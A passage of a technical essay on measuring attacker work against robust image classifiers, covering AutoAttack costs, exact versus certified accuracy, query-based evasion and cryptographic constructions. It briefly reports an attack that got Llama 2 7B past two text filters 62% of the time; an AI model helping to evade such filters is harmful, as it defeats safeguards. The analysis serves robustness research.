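Testing a defence also takes computing time, which is easy to mistake for attacker work. According to Pan and colleagues, AutoAttack needs about 114.6 hours on one NVIDIA V100 processor to evaluate the top-ranked model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and 177.0 hours for the second. The top-ranked model is the network by Bartoldson and colleagues that kept 73.71% accuracy.

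These hours cover the whole test set, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. RobustBench's guidelines call for using all of them, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), so the averages are 41 and 64 seconds per image.

Nearly all of the time goes on images that AutoAttack never breaks. The settings that Croce and Hein chose determine what such an image costs, because it has to go through all four attacks:

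| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy, 100 iterations | 100 | 100 |
| PGD with the second loss, 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes | 1,800 | 900 |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 7,800 | 1,900 |

Pan and colleagues report that attacking the top model took an average of 5,810 forward and 1,431 backward passes per image. The 73.71% of images that survived took 1,900 backward passes each, so they account for 0.7371 × 1,900, or about 1,400, of the 1,431, which is 98%. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes and time is proportional to computation, the survivors took about 113 of the 114.6 hours, or 55 seconds each. The other 2,629 images, including those the network misclassified before any attack, took an average of about 2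 seconds each.

Even the 2 seconds are a poor estimate of T. Croce and Hein's version of PGD, as they describe it, runs all its iterations even after it finds a wrong answer, so an image misclassified at the third step takes as long as one misclassified at the ninetieth. For images that AutoAttack fails to break, the 55 seconds are only the time it takes to reach its preset limits. Doubling every limit would have nearly doubled the total running time, even if no more images had been broken.

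The computation needed for an attack can also fall without any change in the model. The attack by Pan and colleagues reduced the same network's accuracy to 73.59%, slightly lower than AutoAttack did, with an average of 108 forward and 65 backward passes, about a thirty-sixth of AutoAttack's computation. Part of the saving comes from retrying, after the first run, only the images that came close to being misclassified. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) also saves computation by dropping images that look hard to attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests only a quarter of the images and leaves out FAB, which reduces computation by more than three-quarters without making any image easier to attack.

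Attack time also depends on the size of the network. AutoAttack took 54% more hours on the second model than on the first, although it made slightly fewer passes per image. The extra hours came from slower passes, so they aren't evidence that the second model's adversarial examples are harder to find.

A real attacker could need much less or much more work than the evaluator. The attacker may need only one image and can stop as soon as it works. But the evaluator starts with the model's weights and a finished attack program, and an attacker may have to obtain both.

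### Success rates

A well-known comparison with cryptography gives attackers' chances of success, although it too looks as if it were about work. Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* shows three figures credited to David Evans: 2⁻¹²⁸ for cryptography, 2⁻³² for the security of computer systems and 2⁻¹ for machine learning. It also shows the levels at which each field would call a defence broken, which are 2⁻¹²⁷, 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁰ respectively. A cryptographer therefore worries if an attacker's tiny chance of success doubles, while a machine-learning defence counts as broken only when the attack always works.

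The figures are probabilities that an attack succeeds. Carlini's slides are titled "Attack Success Rates in Security". Evans (2017) gave an earlier version of the comparison in a talk, *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, with a column headed "Random guessing attack success probability".

For a cipher, this probability is easy to convert into an amount of work, because the attacker can only test complete keys, and each test takes the same amount of computation. With a chance of 2⁻¹²⁸ per guess, an attacker who makes 2¹⁰⁰ guesses succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁸.

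The 2⁻¹ for machine learning doesn't convert in this way because it is roughly the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds after it has finished running, however long that took. Under seven steps of PGD, the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues got half the test images wrong, which is a rate of 2⁻¹ for at most seven gradient evaluations per image. A network on which PGD needed 7,000 steps to produce the same error rate would also score 2⁻¹. A rate of one half also doesn't mean that two attempts will break any given image, as the ten images that survived 100 runs of AutoAttack show.

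Boreiko and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B behind each of two filters that reject unnatural-looking text, adapting the attack to each filter. The attack succeeded on 62% of requests in both cases, but the median number of operations was 5.17 × 10¹⁶ with one filter and 2.34 × 10¹⁷ with the other, about 4.5 times as many.

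## Why robust accuracy at a fixed budget does not reveal the work

Two equally robust classifiers can differ in attacker work by far more than the two filters did, and there is no limit to the difference. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Exact robust accuracy at a given ε depends only on whether the ball around each original contains an input that the classifier gets wrong.
2. The existence of such an input does not determine how much work it takes to find one.
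3. Two classifiers can therefore have the same exact robust accuracy, even at every ε, while the work needed to break them differs by any factor.

The first premise follows from the definition. A ball with one misclassified image counts against the classifier as much as a ball with a trillion, wherever in the ball they are. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming an "infinitely thorough" attacker, who takes as long as necessary to develop the best attack. Exact robust accuracy is the value that A(ε, w) reaches when w has no limit.

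The second premise needs an example.

### A classifier that is wrong on one part in 2ᵏ of the ball

Suppose a classifier gets every unaltered image right, but around each one it misclassifies a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the ball. The attacker sees only the predicted class, and the misclassified images are scattered so that a near miss gives no hint. The attacker can then do no better than submit random images from the ball. Each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so an attack takes about 2ᵏ queries on average. At 1,000 queries a second, the results are:

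| k | Average queries per image | Average time per image | Exact robust accuracy | Accuracy after 5,000 random guesses per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second | 0% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 17 minutes | 0% | 99.5% |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35 years | 0% | 100.0% |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 million years | 0% | 100.0% |

Every classifier in the table has an exact robust accuracy of zero, because every ball contains a misclassified image. Adding one to k doubles the attacker's work but leaves the accuracy unchanged. Against this attacker, k, unlike ε, behaves like the length of a cryptographic key. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, k could be as high as about 12,557, which corresponds to a single misclassified image in the ball.

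Large values of k also occur in trained networks. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, propose measuring the misclassified fraction, partly because the size of the smallest successful change conveys little about how common adversarial examples are. They tested a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. It should satisfy 500 properties, each over a stated range of inputs, but 172 of them fail for at least one input. For 8 of the 172, ten billion random inputs included no failures. Ten billion is about 2³³, so k is probably above 30 for these eight.

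### How access and method change the work

The 35 years in the table apply only to random guessing. An attacker can search in stages if they can see the classifier's scores and those scores change gradually towards the wrong answer. Webb and colleagues used such a method, adaptive multi-level splitting. It starts with 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 10% that come closest to a failure. It copies these until there are 10,000 again, moves each copy by 1,000 small random steps without letting it fall below the level already reached, and repeats the selection.

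With these settings, each round takes about 10 million queries and narrows the search to about a tenth of the previous region. A fraction of 2⁻⁴⁰ is roughly 10⁻¹², so the search would need about 12 rounds, or 120 million queries. At 1,000 queries a second, this takes 33 hours instead of 35 years. In the collision test, the method found a failure for each of the 172 properties, including the eight that random sampling had missed.

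Gradients can remove the difference in work altogether. The linear classifier described earlier answers "cat" when the score is positive. At ε = 8/255, a random change to every colour value typically moves the score by only about 0.01, because most of the increases and decreases cancel out. So k is about 10 for a cat with a score of 0.033 and about 40 for one with a score of 0.075. For a cat with a score of 0.5, k is above 596 by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random amounts. One gradient evaluation is enough for any of the three cats, because the resulting change lowers the score by 0.96.

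Some neural networks take little work to attack. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that, for two-layer networks with random weights, a single gradient step of suitable length changes the answer with high probability. If the input has d values, the step is about 1/√d as long as the input, apart from a constant factor. For 3,072 values, 1/√d is roughly 2%. The proof works because the gradient hardly changes over such a short distance, so the network behaves almost like a linear classifier. They note, however, that some training methods produce networks that resist a single step but not a series of steps.

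In other networks, the gradients lead attacks away from the errors. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built such networks in *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers, the programs that try to prove a network robust. For each original input in a chosen set, they picked a random point in the ball around it and trained the network to misclassify that point. At the same time, they trained the network to classify correctly at the points an attack searched. They kept the wrong class's score only slightly above the correct class's at the planted point, because a larger gap made the point easier for attacks to find. After training, they discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could still find, which left 206 hidden adversarial examples in 26 networks.

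A standard attack fails to find adversarial examples for these inputs, while Zhou and colleagues can produce them from their own records without searching. Exact robust accuracy counts the inputs as broken in both cases. However, only particular attacks have failed to find the hidden points, and a different method might find them quickly. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, give a stronger guarantee for specially constructed tasks, where adversarial examples exist but no efficient attacker can find them unless standard cryptographic assumptions fail. They also cite a case where the components of the input are independent, the budget limits how many of them may change, and an efficient attacker can always find adversarial examples.

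If the ball around an image contains no misclassified input, no amount of work will find one there. A network with an exact robust accuracy of 70% therefore keeps at least 70% against any attacker who stays within ε. This is a stronger guarantee than a cipher gives, since a long enough key search always succeeds. For the other 30%, T could be anything from a single gradient evaluation to more work than anyone could do. The only general upper limit on T is the work of trying every image in the ball. The argument does not show that the classifiers people use differ greatly in the work they take to break. They might all be about equally easy to attack, but robust accuracy alone would not reveal whether they are.

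### Exact, measured and certified accuracy

Published figures are rarely exact. According to Croce and colleagues, computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard for the usual norm balls even when the network has a single layer, which means that no known method is efficient in every case. Evaluators therefore usually report measured accuracy, which comes from an attack, or certified accuracy, which comes from proofs. Each has different implications for attacker work:

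| Figure | Images counted as robust | Work to break those images | Work to break the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | No permitted change succeeds | Infinite | Finite, but otherwise unknown |
| Measured | One attack failed within its limit | More than the limit for that run, unknown for other attacks | No more than the limit for that attack |
| Certified | A proof rules out every permitted change | Infinite, if the proof is correct | Unknown, and may be infinite |

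Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, expressed a network as a set of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, then ran a solver that either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.4, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the exact robust accuracy was 51.02%. An earlier proof method certified 37.51% of the test images as robust, and accuracy under PGD was 60.78%.

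On a test set of 10,000 images, exact and measured robust accuracy differ by 976 images. PGD failed on all of them, but the solver found an adversarial example within the budget for each. The solver averaged about five seconds per image over the whole test set. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter write in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that a failed attack shows only that "a specific attack was unable to find any". Another 1,351 images were robust although the earlier method could not certify them. The lack of a certificate therefore does not show whether an image can be attacked in one gradient step or not at all within the budget.

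The solver's running time does not measure attacker work either. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture but different training. At ε = 0.1, the solver averaged 3.5 seconds per image on one and 136 seconds on the other. They attribute the difference mainly to the number of units that might be on for some inputs in the ball and off for others, which averaged 121 in the first network and 546 in the second. To prove that an image is robust, the solver has to account for every combination of these units, whereas an attacker needs to find only one misclassified input in the ball.

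### Certificates that may be wrong

Some certificates carry a small probability of error. The main example is randomized smoothing, which builds a new classifier from an existing one by adding random noise to the image and taking the class that the existing classifier gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the existing classifier gives the top class with probability at least p, then Cohen and colleagues prove that no change with an ℓ2 norm below

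R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations under the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, R is about 0.5.

The theorem is certain, but nobody can compute the probability p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each image, then used a lower bound for p cautious enough that each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images received a certificate, we might expect up to ten to be false. For this reason they call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy.

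This 0.1% is the chance that the evaluator drew an unlucky set of noisy copies and so set R too high, not an attacker's chance of success per attempt. If the certificate is correct, no perturbation within R will change the smoothed classifier's answer, however many the attacker tries. If it is false, an adversarial example may exist within R, but the 0.1% does not measure how hard it would be to find.

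The evaluator does the work of classifying the 100,000 copies, which took about 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a trade-off between the number of copies, the risk of a false certificate and the risk of missing a true one. If a classifier gives every input the same class, its true radius is infinite, but with a 0.1% error limit, 1,000 copies can certify a radius of only about 2.5σ, and 100,000 copies about 3.8σ. Certified accuracy can therefore rise because the evaluator used more copies, without any change in the classifier or in the work needed to attack it.

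The certificate also applies to an ideal classifier that averages over all possible noise. A deployed version must vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input, and it returns no answer if the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the vote nearly even with a change slightly smaller than R, so the deployed version often returns no answer.

Proofs that don't use random sampling can still fail because of bugs in the software. In a 2023 competition for verifiers, one program reported proofs of every property in a set of image-classification problems, and the organisers later found these results unsound. Zhou and colleagues found bugs in three leading verifiers by testing them with their hidden adversarial examples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes the same kind of test. Carlini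 and colleagues note that even a correct proof gives no guarantee for images the evaluator did not check, so a certified accuracy of 60% on a test set proves nothing about a new photograph.

### Does naming the attack include the work?

One objection is that published figures already account for work, because they are reported with the attack used, and the attack has a limit. AutoAttack, for instance, makes at most a fixed number of passes per image. On this view, "73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255", the result for the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, specifies both ε and w.

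The objection is partly right. A figure from a named attack contains more information than exact robust accuracy if the reader knows the attack's settings. It gives an upper bound on A(ε, w) at one value of w, because the best attacker with the same resources would do at least as well as AutoAttack. The bound may be loose, as Pan and colleagues showed by attacking the same network with much less work.

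Robust accuracy also does not show how many steps each successful attack took. Suppose an evaluator runs PGD for up to 1,000 steps on two networks, and each ends with 50% accuracy. Every successful attack took 3 steps on the first network and 900 on the second. An attacker limited to 100 steps would still reduce the first network's accuracy to 50%, but would not succeed on any image against the second.

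In practice, most successful attacks succeed within a few steps. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reports how many PGD steps it took to break images on 12 networks trained to resist attacks, with a limit of 1,000 steps. Accuracy after the attack ranged from 38.9% to 67.5%, but the median for the broken images was 2 or 3 steps on every network. The median was also 3 steps on an undefended ImageNet network, whose accuracy such attacks can bring close to zero. The training reduced the number of images the attack broke, but a typical broken image still took about as few steps. Using the 1,000-step limit to estimate that work would overstate it several hundred times.

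Robust accuracy does not show whether more work would break the images that survive the attack. Some images are misclassified only after thousands of steps. Others will never be misclassified in the same run, however long it lasts, because PGD with a fixed step size can return to a perturbed image it has already visited. Each step depends only on the current perturbed image, so the attack then repeats the same loop. A different starting point or another attack might still succeed.

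Evaluators also choose the iteration limit for reasons largely unrelated to a real attacker's resources. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations to check that the success rate does not rise, and remark that few realistic attackers could compute 100 iterations but not 1,000. An evaluator who follows this advice picks a limit high enough that the result no longer depends on it. This makes measured accuracy a better estimate of exact robust accuracy but a poorer guide to the work the successful attacks needed.

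### Accuracy at every ε

Reporting accuracy for every ε still does not reveal the attacker's work. The exact curve depends on only one number per image, the distance to the nearest misclassified input. If the true minimum distances for the four images in the earlier example are 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 12/255, any other classifier with the same four distances has the same curve.

Two classifiers with the same robust accuracy curve can still differ in how much of the ball they misclassify. Suppose the misclassified region near each image is a cone, with its tip at the stated distance and its wide end pointing away from the image. The cones are broad in the first classifier and very thin in the second, but the curves are identical because the tips are in the same places. At 10/255, three of the four images have adversarial examples under both classifiers, but an attacker who guesses at random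 will need far more queries to hit a thin cone. Making the cones thinner increases the work without limit and leaves the whole curve unchanged. The difference disappears only at budgets so large that the ball includes ordinary pictures of other classes, which the attacker can submit without a search.

A measured curve has the same problem as a single figure, because the attack used to measure it also has a limit, such as the 500 steps that Scionis and colleagues allowed. If the attack misses the needles within that limit, the second classifier will look more robust than the first at every ε. The curve would not show whether finding the needles takes 501 steps or a billion.

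## Defining risk against attackers limited in both ways

Telling such classifiers apart takes a definition of risk that limits the attacker's search as well as the size of the change. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, came close to one while studying spam filters and other classifiers that label each input malicious or harmless. Their cost function, mentioned earlier, gives the loss a(x) from sending x instead of an ideal input, such as the most persuasive version of a spam message. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it lets through, and can submit others to see which of them pass. The lowest cost of any input that passes is the minimal adversarial cost:

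MAC = min { a(x) : the classifier labels x harmless }.

This is the counterpart of the smallest successful change in a minimum-norm attack. Lowd and Meek then ask how many queries the attacker needs to find an input with this cost. They call a family of classifiers ACRE learnable (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if the number of queries grows at most polynomially with the number of features, n, and the lengths of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting inputs. Polynomial growth is growth like n² or n³, rather than exponential growth like 2ⁿ. If this many queries only guarantee an input whose cost is within a factor k of the lowest, the family is ACRE k-learnable.

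Their main results concern linear classifiers, with a cost that adds up the sizes of the changes to all the features, each multiplied by that feature's cost per unit. If the features can take any value, the attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as they like. The attacker changes the blocked input into the passing one, a feature at a time, until the classifier's answer flips, which reveals a feature that matters. They then search along each of the other features in turn to compare its weight with that feature's weight. The lowest-cost attack puts the whole change into the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost. Suppose the score has to fall by 6. Using a feature that lowers it by 4 per unit, at a cost of 2 per unit, would cost 3 in total, while using one that lowers it by 3 per unit, at a cost of 1 per unit, would cost 2.

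Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in an email, are harder to work with. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the answer is NP-hard. But if every change counts equally, an attacker can still use polynomially many queries to find a message that passes and has at most twice the minimum number of changes from the ideal spam. They start with the message that passes and repeatedly undo one difference from the ideal spam, or replace two differences with one, as long as the result still passes.

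Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, at a cost of one per word changed:

| Filter | Words the spammer could use | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |

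With the shorter list, the simulated spammer made about a tenth as many queries but had to change more words. A spammer with few test accounts might prefer the short list, and one who wants to keep the sales pitch intact might prefer the long one. The medians leave out runs in which the attacker never found a feature that mattered, which were 16% of runs on naive Bayes and 28% on maximum entropy.

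ACRE learning puts no limit on computation between queries. For some classifiers, Lowd and Meek's attacker learns the whole rule from polynomially many queries, then finds the lowest-cost input by brute force. This search may take exponential time but needs no further queries. Attackers often don't need the whole rule. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) covers classifiers in which the inputs of one class form a convex region. Mapping such a region can take exponentially many queries, but the paper's attacks find an input of nearly the lowest cost without mapping it.

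In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) fix ε and count queries. They define query complexity as the smallest number of queries that allows some attacker, for 99% of training sets, to cause at least half the errors that an all-powerful attacker could cause within ε. If 40% of inputs have adversarial examples, the attacker has to fool the classifier on 20%. The attacker knows the task and the training method but not the training data, and has unlimited computing power. Under a variant of this definition, they prove that for a nearest-neighbour classifier on an artificial two-dimensional task, the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples.

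### The security game

Garg and colleagues limit computation too, in a game modelled on those that cryptographers use:

1. A challenger trains a classifier h on examples drawn from some distribution.
2. The challenger draws a new input x with its correct label y, and gives both to the attacker.
3. The attacker may query h and draw more examples, and then submits an input x′.

The classifier h may reject an input instead of labelling it. If the attacker changes x, they win only if x′ differs from x in at most b places, h does not reject it, and h gives it a label other than y. If they submit x unchanged, they win whenever h does not output y, including when h rejects x, so a classifier cannot become robust by rejecting everything.

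AdvRisk(b, s) is the highest probability of winning that any attacker can achieve with at most b changes and a circuit of size at most s. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of elementary logic operations, and its size is the number of operations. Special components let it query h. In the basic game the attacker has only black-box access, but Garg and colleagues note that a stronger version can give the attacker the classifier itself.

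For a given classifier, accuracy is whatever the attacker leaves:

A(ε, w) = 1 − AdvRisk(ε, w),

where a norm bound ε can replace the count of changes, and any unit of work can replace circuit size. Several properties follow:

- A(0, w) is ordinary accuracy for every w, because the attacker can only submit x itself.
- A(ε, 0) is also ordinary accuracy, if an attacker who does no work can only return x.
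- A(ε, w) never rises as w grows, because an attacker who may do more work can still run the cheaper attack. It never rises with ε either, as shown earlier.
- Once w is large enough to try every input in the ball, A(ε, w) equals exact robust accuracy.

A(ε, w) therefore lies between exact robust accuracy and ordinary accuracy at any finite w. For a particular attack, the share of inputs with T(x, ε) > w is an upper bound on A(ε, w). Suppose an attack breaks three of four images after 3, 40 and 900 gradient evaluations and never breaks the fourth. Then A(ε, w) is at most 75% at w = 10, 50% at w = 100 and 25% at w = 1,000.

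Defining risk over "any attacker" is a problem when the test set is fixed, because a circuit could store a successful adversarial example for every CIFAR-10 test image that has one. With 10,000 images of 3,072 values and 8 bits per value, this is about 250 million bits. A forward pass of 5 billion floating-point operations, at 10,000 gates each, takes 5 × 10¹³ gates, or about 200,000 times the number of stored bits. Measured by circuit size alone, the attacker could break every breakable test image with far less work than it takes to classify one. This circuit counts even if nobody knows how to find the examples it stores, because the definition uses the best circuit that exists.

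Garg and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing x afresh from a distribution that can have too many inputs to store. For a fixed test set, the definition has to either exclude attackers who prepared for those images or count that preparation as work.

### A classifier that only an unlimited attacker can fool

For the first of the specially constructed tasks mentioned earlier, Garg and colleagues start with any classifier h whose error rate is ordinarily small, α, but much larger, β, when an attacker may change b bits of the input. They then build a new task around h using digital signatures. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but no efficient attacker can sign a new message without the secret key.

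Every input in the new task has three parts:

- the original input x;
- a short signature of x;
- the public key, written in an error-correcting code of length n, which lets a reader recover the key even if someone has changed a fixed fraction of its bits.

The new classifier recovers the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid for x, the classifier outputs h(x), and otherwise it rejects the input.

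Each example has its own pair of keys. If the whole task used a single pair, the learner would have to receive the public key separately from the examples, and nobody without the secret key could generate new examples. With separate keys, the public key has to be in the error-correcting code. Otherwise, the attacker could create a new pair of keys, sign an altered x with the new secret key, and replace the public key in the input with the new public key.

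Suppose x is a CIFAR-10 image of 24,576 bits, the signature has 256 bits, and the encoded key has a million bits, of which the code can correct any 50,000. An efficient attacker who may change 50,000 bits has three things to alter:

- *The signature alone.* This gains nothing, because the classifier either rejects the input or gives the same answer as before.
- *The key.* The classifier corrects up to 50,000 changed bits and recovers the original key.
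- *The image.* The attacker has enough budget to replace every bit of it, but any new image needs a new valid signature, which they cannot produce.

The efficient attacker is left with the images that h already gets wrong, so the risk stays at about α. An attacker with unlimited computation can change b bits of the image to fool h, then try the 2²⁵⁶ possible signatures until one passes. If b is 20, this changes at most 276 bits. The efficient attacker fails even with about 180 times that budget.

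In general, the efficient attacker fails even with a budget proportional to n, while the unlimited attacker needs a budget of only b plus the signature length, which can grow as slowly as a power of log n. Signatures this short require the assumption that some functions are easy to compute but take exponential work to reverse. For every attacker whose circuit size is polynomial in n, the theorem limits the risk to α plus a probability that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial, but it does not give a figure for a particular n. If the best way to forge a 256-bit signature took 2¹⁰⁰ operations, A(ε, w) would stay close to 1 − α for practical values of w and could fall once w reached about 2¹⁰⁰.

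The signature leaves h as easy to fool as before. It works because the attacker receives the input after someone has signed it. If a camera signed its photographs, an attacker could not alter the files undetected, but could still put stickers on a stop sign, and the camera would sign the photograph of it.

### When the classifier may not reject

Some classifiers must always give an answer, such as one that reads traffic signs for a self-driving car. Garg and colleagues therefore give another construction with two labels and no rejections. Each input contains a message and a public key, both encoded with error-correcting codes, and n copies of a string. The string is a valid signature of the message when the label is 1, and a random string that isn't a valid signature when the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one of the n copies is a valid signature.

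The attacker cannot turn a 1 into a 0, because spoiling all n copies takes more changes than the budget allows. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes only one valid signature, but an efficient attacker cannot forge one. The risk from efficient attackers is therefore close to 0. An attacker with unlimited computation can find a valid signature by trying every possibility, then write it over one copy. This works on every input with label 0, which is half of them, so the risk is 1/2.

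This construction has about the widest gap possible for two equally common labels, but its task is less like ordinary classification. The label only records whether the input carries a valid signature, whereas the signature construction with rejection can be wrapped around an existing image classifier.

### Any such gap requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose efficient attackers have a noticeably lower chance of success than unlimited ones, and that drawing examples, training the classifier and measuring distances are all efficient. Then some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, must be hard on average. Finding an adversarial example is in NP because checking one takes a distance measurement and a single run of the classifier.

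For a trained classifier and a sampled input x, the proof expresses the statement "some x′ within b of x gets the wrong label" as a logical formula with yes-or-no variables. Any assignment of values that makes the formula true describes an adversarial example. Since unlimited attackers succeed more often than efficient ones, some of these formulas have solutions that efficient methods miss. Combining many formulas widens this gap until almost every combined formula has a solution but efficient methods almost never find one.

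Proving a gap of this kind without assumptions would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is an open problem, so lower bounds on A(ε, w) are hard to obtain when w counts computation. A certificate gives such a bound, but only by ruling out adversarial examples altogether. Bounds on queries can be easier to prove. Głuch and Urbanke needed no computational assumption, because their attacker lacks information about the classifier and can only get it by querying it.

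### Tasks where efficient attackers do as well

Garg and colleagues leave open whether any natural task, such as image classification, has a similar gap. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, had already found the efficient attack mentioned earlier, which applies when inputs have n independent components and the budget limits how many can change. If the classifier already makes errors at some constant rate, a polynomial-time attacker can make it wrong on almost every input by changing about √n components.

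The attack goes through the components in order. At each one, it repeatedly fills in the rest of the input at random to estimate the chance that the finished input is misclassified. If another value would raise that chance by about 1/√n or more, the attack uses it. It also replaces a value that lowers the chance, and otherwise leaves the component unchanged. The attacker needs only black-box access and a way to check the correct answers.

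The constants matter at realistic sizes. To raise an error rate of μ to ρ, the theorem promises an average of at most

(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

changes. Going from 10% errors to 99% takes up to 46,000 changes when n is a million, or 4.6% of the components. When n is 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, the bound is about 2,550, or 83% of them. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, improved the method so that it also works from much smaller error rates, such as 1/n. Apart from a constant factor, their attack needs no more changes than the best general guarantee that an adversarial example exists.

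They also found that an efficient attacker in this setting must query inputs far from the original, even though its final submission has to be close. Confining the queries to the ball as well would therefore greatly increase the attacker's work.

These attacks do not contradict the signature construction, because the signature depends on every bit of x, so the components are far from independent. The pixels of a photograph aren't independent either, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. The theorems therefore don't settle what happens with photographs.

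### Worst-case hardness and ordinary networks

Attacking neural networks is hard in the worst case. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within ε of a given input is NP-complete. ReLU networks, which set negative intermediate values to zero, are among the most common kinds. The proof builds a network that computes a logical formula, so fooling the network also solves the formula. An attack that worked efficiently on every ReLU network would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently.

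This does not make any particular trained network hard to attack. Marro and Lombardi chose the networks in their proof without regard to whether training would produce them. They also measured how well ordinary attacks do on small trained networks, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran seven methods, one of which just added random noise, on about 2,250 MNIST images and 2,270 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they compared the smallest successful ℓ∞ change that any method found with the true minimum from the solver by Tjeng and colleagues.

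With moderate settings, the seven attacks overestimated the minimum by an average of 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 the difference was less than 1/255, a single colour step, for almost 99% of images. The attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The exact solver, a slower run of the same attacks and some test runs together took about 45,000 processor-core hours on a cluster.

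The worst case did not appear on these networks, but the comparison leaves out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver did not establish the exact minimum. Those cases may include the hardest images to attack. The networks were also tiny, and they classified at most 56% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. No exact solver can find the minimum for a large modern network, so nobody knows how close attacks come to it there.

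Marro and Lombardi also describe a defence, Counter-Attack, that uses worst-case hardness. Before answering, it runs an exact attack on the input and flags the input if any point within ε gets a different answer. An adversarial example within ε of a correctly classified original is always flagged, because the original gets a different answer, so no attack within ε can succeed. An attacker with a larger budget has to find a misclassified input whose whole ε-ball gets the same wrong answer. In the worst case, this is harder than any problem in NP, under a standard conjecture. Protection beyond ε therefore depends only on how much work the attacker has to do, and Marro and Lombardi expect attacks to be easy in practice if the attacker's budget is much larger than ε. The defender also has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input.

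### Hard to attack and hard to train

Computational limits can also work against the defender. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. An efficient learner can find an accurate classifier for this task, but no efficient learner that relies on statistical averages over the data, as most common methods do, can find a robust one.

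Training is the hard problem here, and any classifier the learner does find may be easy to attack. In the signature construction, the attack is the hard problem. Marro and Lombardi compare the two problems for ReLU networks and find that training is harder in the worst case. An attacker needs one input that fools the network, while the defender needs weights for which no permitted input does. Under the same conjecture, the defender's problem is harder than NP, even for a single original image.

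Garg and colleagues added their signatures to a task of the kind that Bubeck and colleagues studied. No efficient learner can produce a classifier for the resulting task that withstands unlimited attackers, but there is a classifier that withstands efficient attackers.

More recent theory limits the work of both sides. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, proved that every learning task has at least one of three things: a defence, an attack that fools all efficient defenders, or a watermark that lets the owner prove a model is theirs. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, showed that classification tasks don't need the watermark option if one side has roughly the square of the other's resources. For a learnable task and a circuit size S, there is either an attack of size about S that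 fools every defender much smaller than √S, or a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S.

The guarantees are weak in absolute terms. In one example, the attack causes errors on only 21% of inputs. The defence counts as successful if it keeps errors to 54%, or if it flags the attacker's inputs at a rate that differs from the usual rate by 0.1 percentage points.

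These results also have no ε. The attacker may submit any inputs that a defender with limited computation cannot tell from ordinary ones. The limit on the defender's computation thus takes the place of the perturbation budget in the game of Garg and colleagues.

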